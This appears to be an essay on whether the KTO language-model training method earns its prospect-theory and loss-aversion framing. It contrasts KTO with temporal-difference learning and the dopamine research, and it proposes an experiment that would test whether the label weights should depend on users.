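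According to both critiques, some metaphors contributed new ideas. In metalworking, annealing means cooling a metal slowly so that its atoms can settle into an orderly structure. Simulated annealing borrows the idea of temperature. At first the algorithm often accepts changes that make a solution worse, which helps it escape dead ends, and it accepts fewer of them as the "temperature" falls. Camacho-Villalón et al. (2022) first ask whether a metaphor brings useful concepts to the problem.

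KTO offered a way to train on single ratings with a moving baseline, so it was not just an old method under a new name. Its label weights, however, work as ordinary class weights. Calling them "loss aversion" is closer to renaming an existing technique, as harmony search does when it calls a solution a "harmony".

### A theory that earned support on both sides

An analogy between psychology and computing can also lead to good evidence about both. The best example is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, partly to model how animals learn to expect rewards. The method improves a prediction by comparing it with the reward that arrives plus the next prediction:

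$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here r is the reward, V is the predicted future reward, γ discounts later rewards, and δ is the prediction error. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro used the method to train TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself and became nearly as good as the best human players. Its success was good evidence that the algorithm works, but it provided hardly any evidence about brains.

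The evidence about brains came from recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that these neurons behaved much like δ. Suppose a light always comes shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. Before the animal learns this, the juice is a surprise and produces a δ of 1. Afterwards, the surprise comes with the light, and the expected juice produces a δ of 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice does not arrive, δ is −1. The neurons first responded to the juice, then to the signal that preceded it, and their activity dipped at the time the juice was due if it did not come.

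If dopamine simply registered pleasure, the neurons should have kept responding to the juice. The recordings resemble the second row of the table because a leading rival theory made them unlikely. Later experiments tested whether dopamine activity causes learning. Rats normally learn little about a new signal if an older one already predicts the reward. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats then learned about the new signal.

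Ideas also passed from AI to neuroscience. AI researchers found that programs could learn better by predicting a range of possible rewards instead of only the average. Will Dabney and colleagues looked for the same pattern in mice and reported in 2020 that some dopamine neurons behave as if they expect larger rewards than others do. The theory is still disputed. In 2022, for example, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine fits better with a model in which animals look back from a reward to find its cause.

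KTO has nothing comparable on the human side, since its experiments did not measure how people value answers.

### Is the psychological explanation worth keeping?

One reason to keep the theory is that it helps researchers decide which training objectives to try, since there are too many to test them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a line of research that treats discovery as a search through possible solutions, in which rules of thumb help the searcher avoid unpromising areas. These rules don't guarantee a good solution, but they are more efficient than trying solutions at random.

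Prospect theory can be a useful source of ideas for training methods even if it is wrong about readers. It assigns a value to one outcome at a time, which naturally raises the question of whether a model could learn from one rating at a time. It also suggests untried designs, such as choosing a different objective for each person, a possibility that Ethayarajh and colleagues raise. But Jung and colleagues reached a method similar to KTO by treating ratings as a classification problem, so the psychology was not the only way to arrive at KTO's main idea.

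The psychological explanation can also mislead developers about how to set the label weights. Someone who believes the weights represent loss aversion might count undesirable answers twice as heavily as desirable ones, which lowered most scores in the KTO paper's own tests. They might also fail to adjust the weights when one kind of answer is much rarer than the other.

The label "human-aware" could also reassure customers without justification, because they could easily take it to mean that a method serves people better. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that it means something narrower, and they warn that the people who supplied their feedback data do not represent the wider population. Changing the value curve cannot correct for the missing ratings. They also warn that models trained with KTO could make people's preferences more alike, because those preferences change in response to the models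 people use.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, list four common faults in the field's papers, including the failure to distinguish explanation from speculation. Internal covariate shift, a proposed explanation for batch normalization's success, is a good example. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) credits Lipton and Steinhardt with pointing out that nobody had rigorously shown this explanation to be correct.

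The KTO paper is a little more cautious, noting in its conclusion that successful objectives have counterparts in prospect theory, "suggesting that they work in part because they reflect human biases". The resemblance can suggest that hypothesis, but the experiments did not test it against the alternatives. Later descriptions for developers omitted the word "suggesting" and stated that the label weights reflect human loss aversion.

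Lipton and Steinhardt's remedy is "don't do it". For KTO, this would mean presenting prospect theory as the source of the idea, the benchmark results as evidence that the method works, and the psychological explanation as an open hypothesis.

### An experiment that could tell the difference

Researchers could test the hypothesis by checking whether the best label weights depend on who uses the model. They would first need to measure λ in a setting where answers have real consequences. Participants could do paid work with an AI assistant, where good answers save them time and bad ones waste it. Participants would then choose between no change and a gamble with equal chances of saving 10 minutes or losing some other amount of time.

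If the losses were 5, 7, 10, 14 and 20 minutes, the corresponding λ values would be about 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 and 0.5. These are balanced around 1, so careless answers would pull a typical estimate toward 1 instead of above it. The researchers should shuffle the questions and make neither option the default. They could then identify a loss-tolerant group with a λ of about 0.5 and a loss-averse group with a λ of about 2.

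Next, they would train models with KTO on one shared set of labels. The labels need to be shared because loss-averse people might give more thumbs-down ratings, and a heavier weight would then count their caution twice. The researchers would test five ratios of the undesirable weight to the desirable one (0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8), both with equal numbers of good and bad answers and with four good answers for each bad one. They would repeat this on two tasks, such as routine emails and medical questions, with three training runs for each combination, for a total of 60 models.

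Both groups would then use the same models without knowing the settings and choose which models to keep using. A mathematics benchmark could not replace their judgments. The table shows the best ratio that each explanation predicts for a given task.

| What determines the best ratio | Equal numbers, loss-tolerant users | Equal numbers, loss-averse users | Four good per bad, loss-tolerant users | Four good per bad, loss-averse users |
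|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' λ, with a correction for class balance | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Class balance alone | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

If the task matters most, the two groups should prefer the same ratio as each other on each task, and a higher ratio for medical questions than for emails.

A clear match with the first row would be strong evidence. If λ were irrelevant and which of the five ratios did best were a matter of luck, both groups would match the prediction for equal numbers only 1 time in 25. If a match had a 60 percent chance under the psychological explanation, seeing one would raise a 50 percent belief in that explanation to about 94 percent. But a clear answer would take a lot of data. To reduce the margin of error for the difference between two models to 3 percentage points, the researchers would need about 2,100 independent judgments of each.

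A match would support setting the weights to suit the users, but it would not prove that loss aversion explains the match, because some participants may have good reasons to mind losing a minute more than they value saving one. The experiment also would not test KTO's curve.

To test the curve, researchers could borrow the approach behind Kaon and replace the supposedly human feature with one that has no basis in psychology, such as a straight line that becomes flat beyond a fixed distance from the reference point. Like KTO's curve, this clipped line would limit the influence of wrong labels, but its sensitivity would stay constant up to that distance and then drop to zero instead of diminishing gradually. If models trained with it did just as well after equally careful tuning, the gradual human-like curve would be unnecessary.
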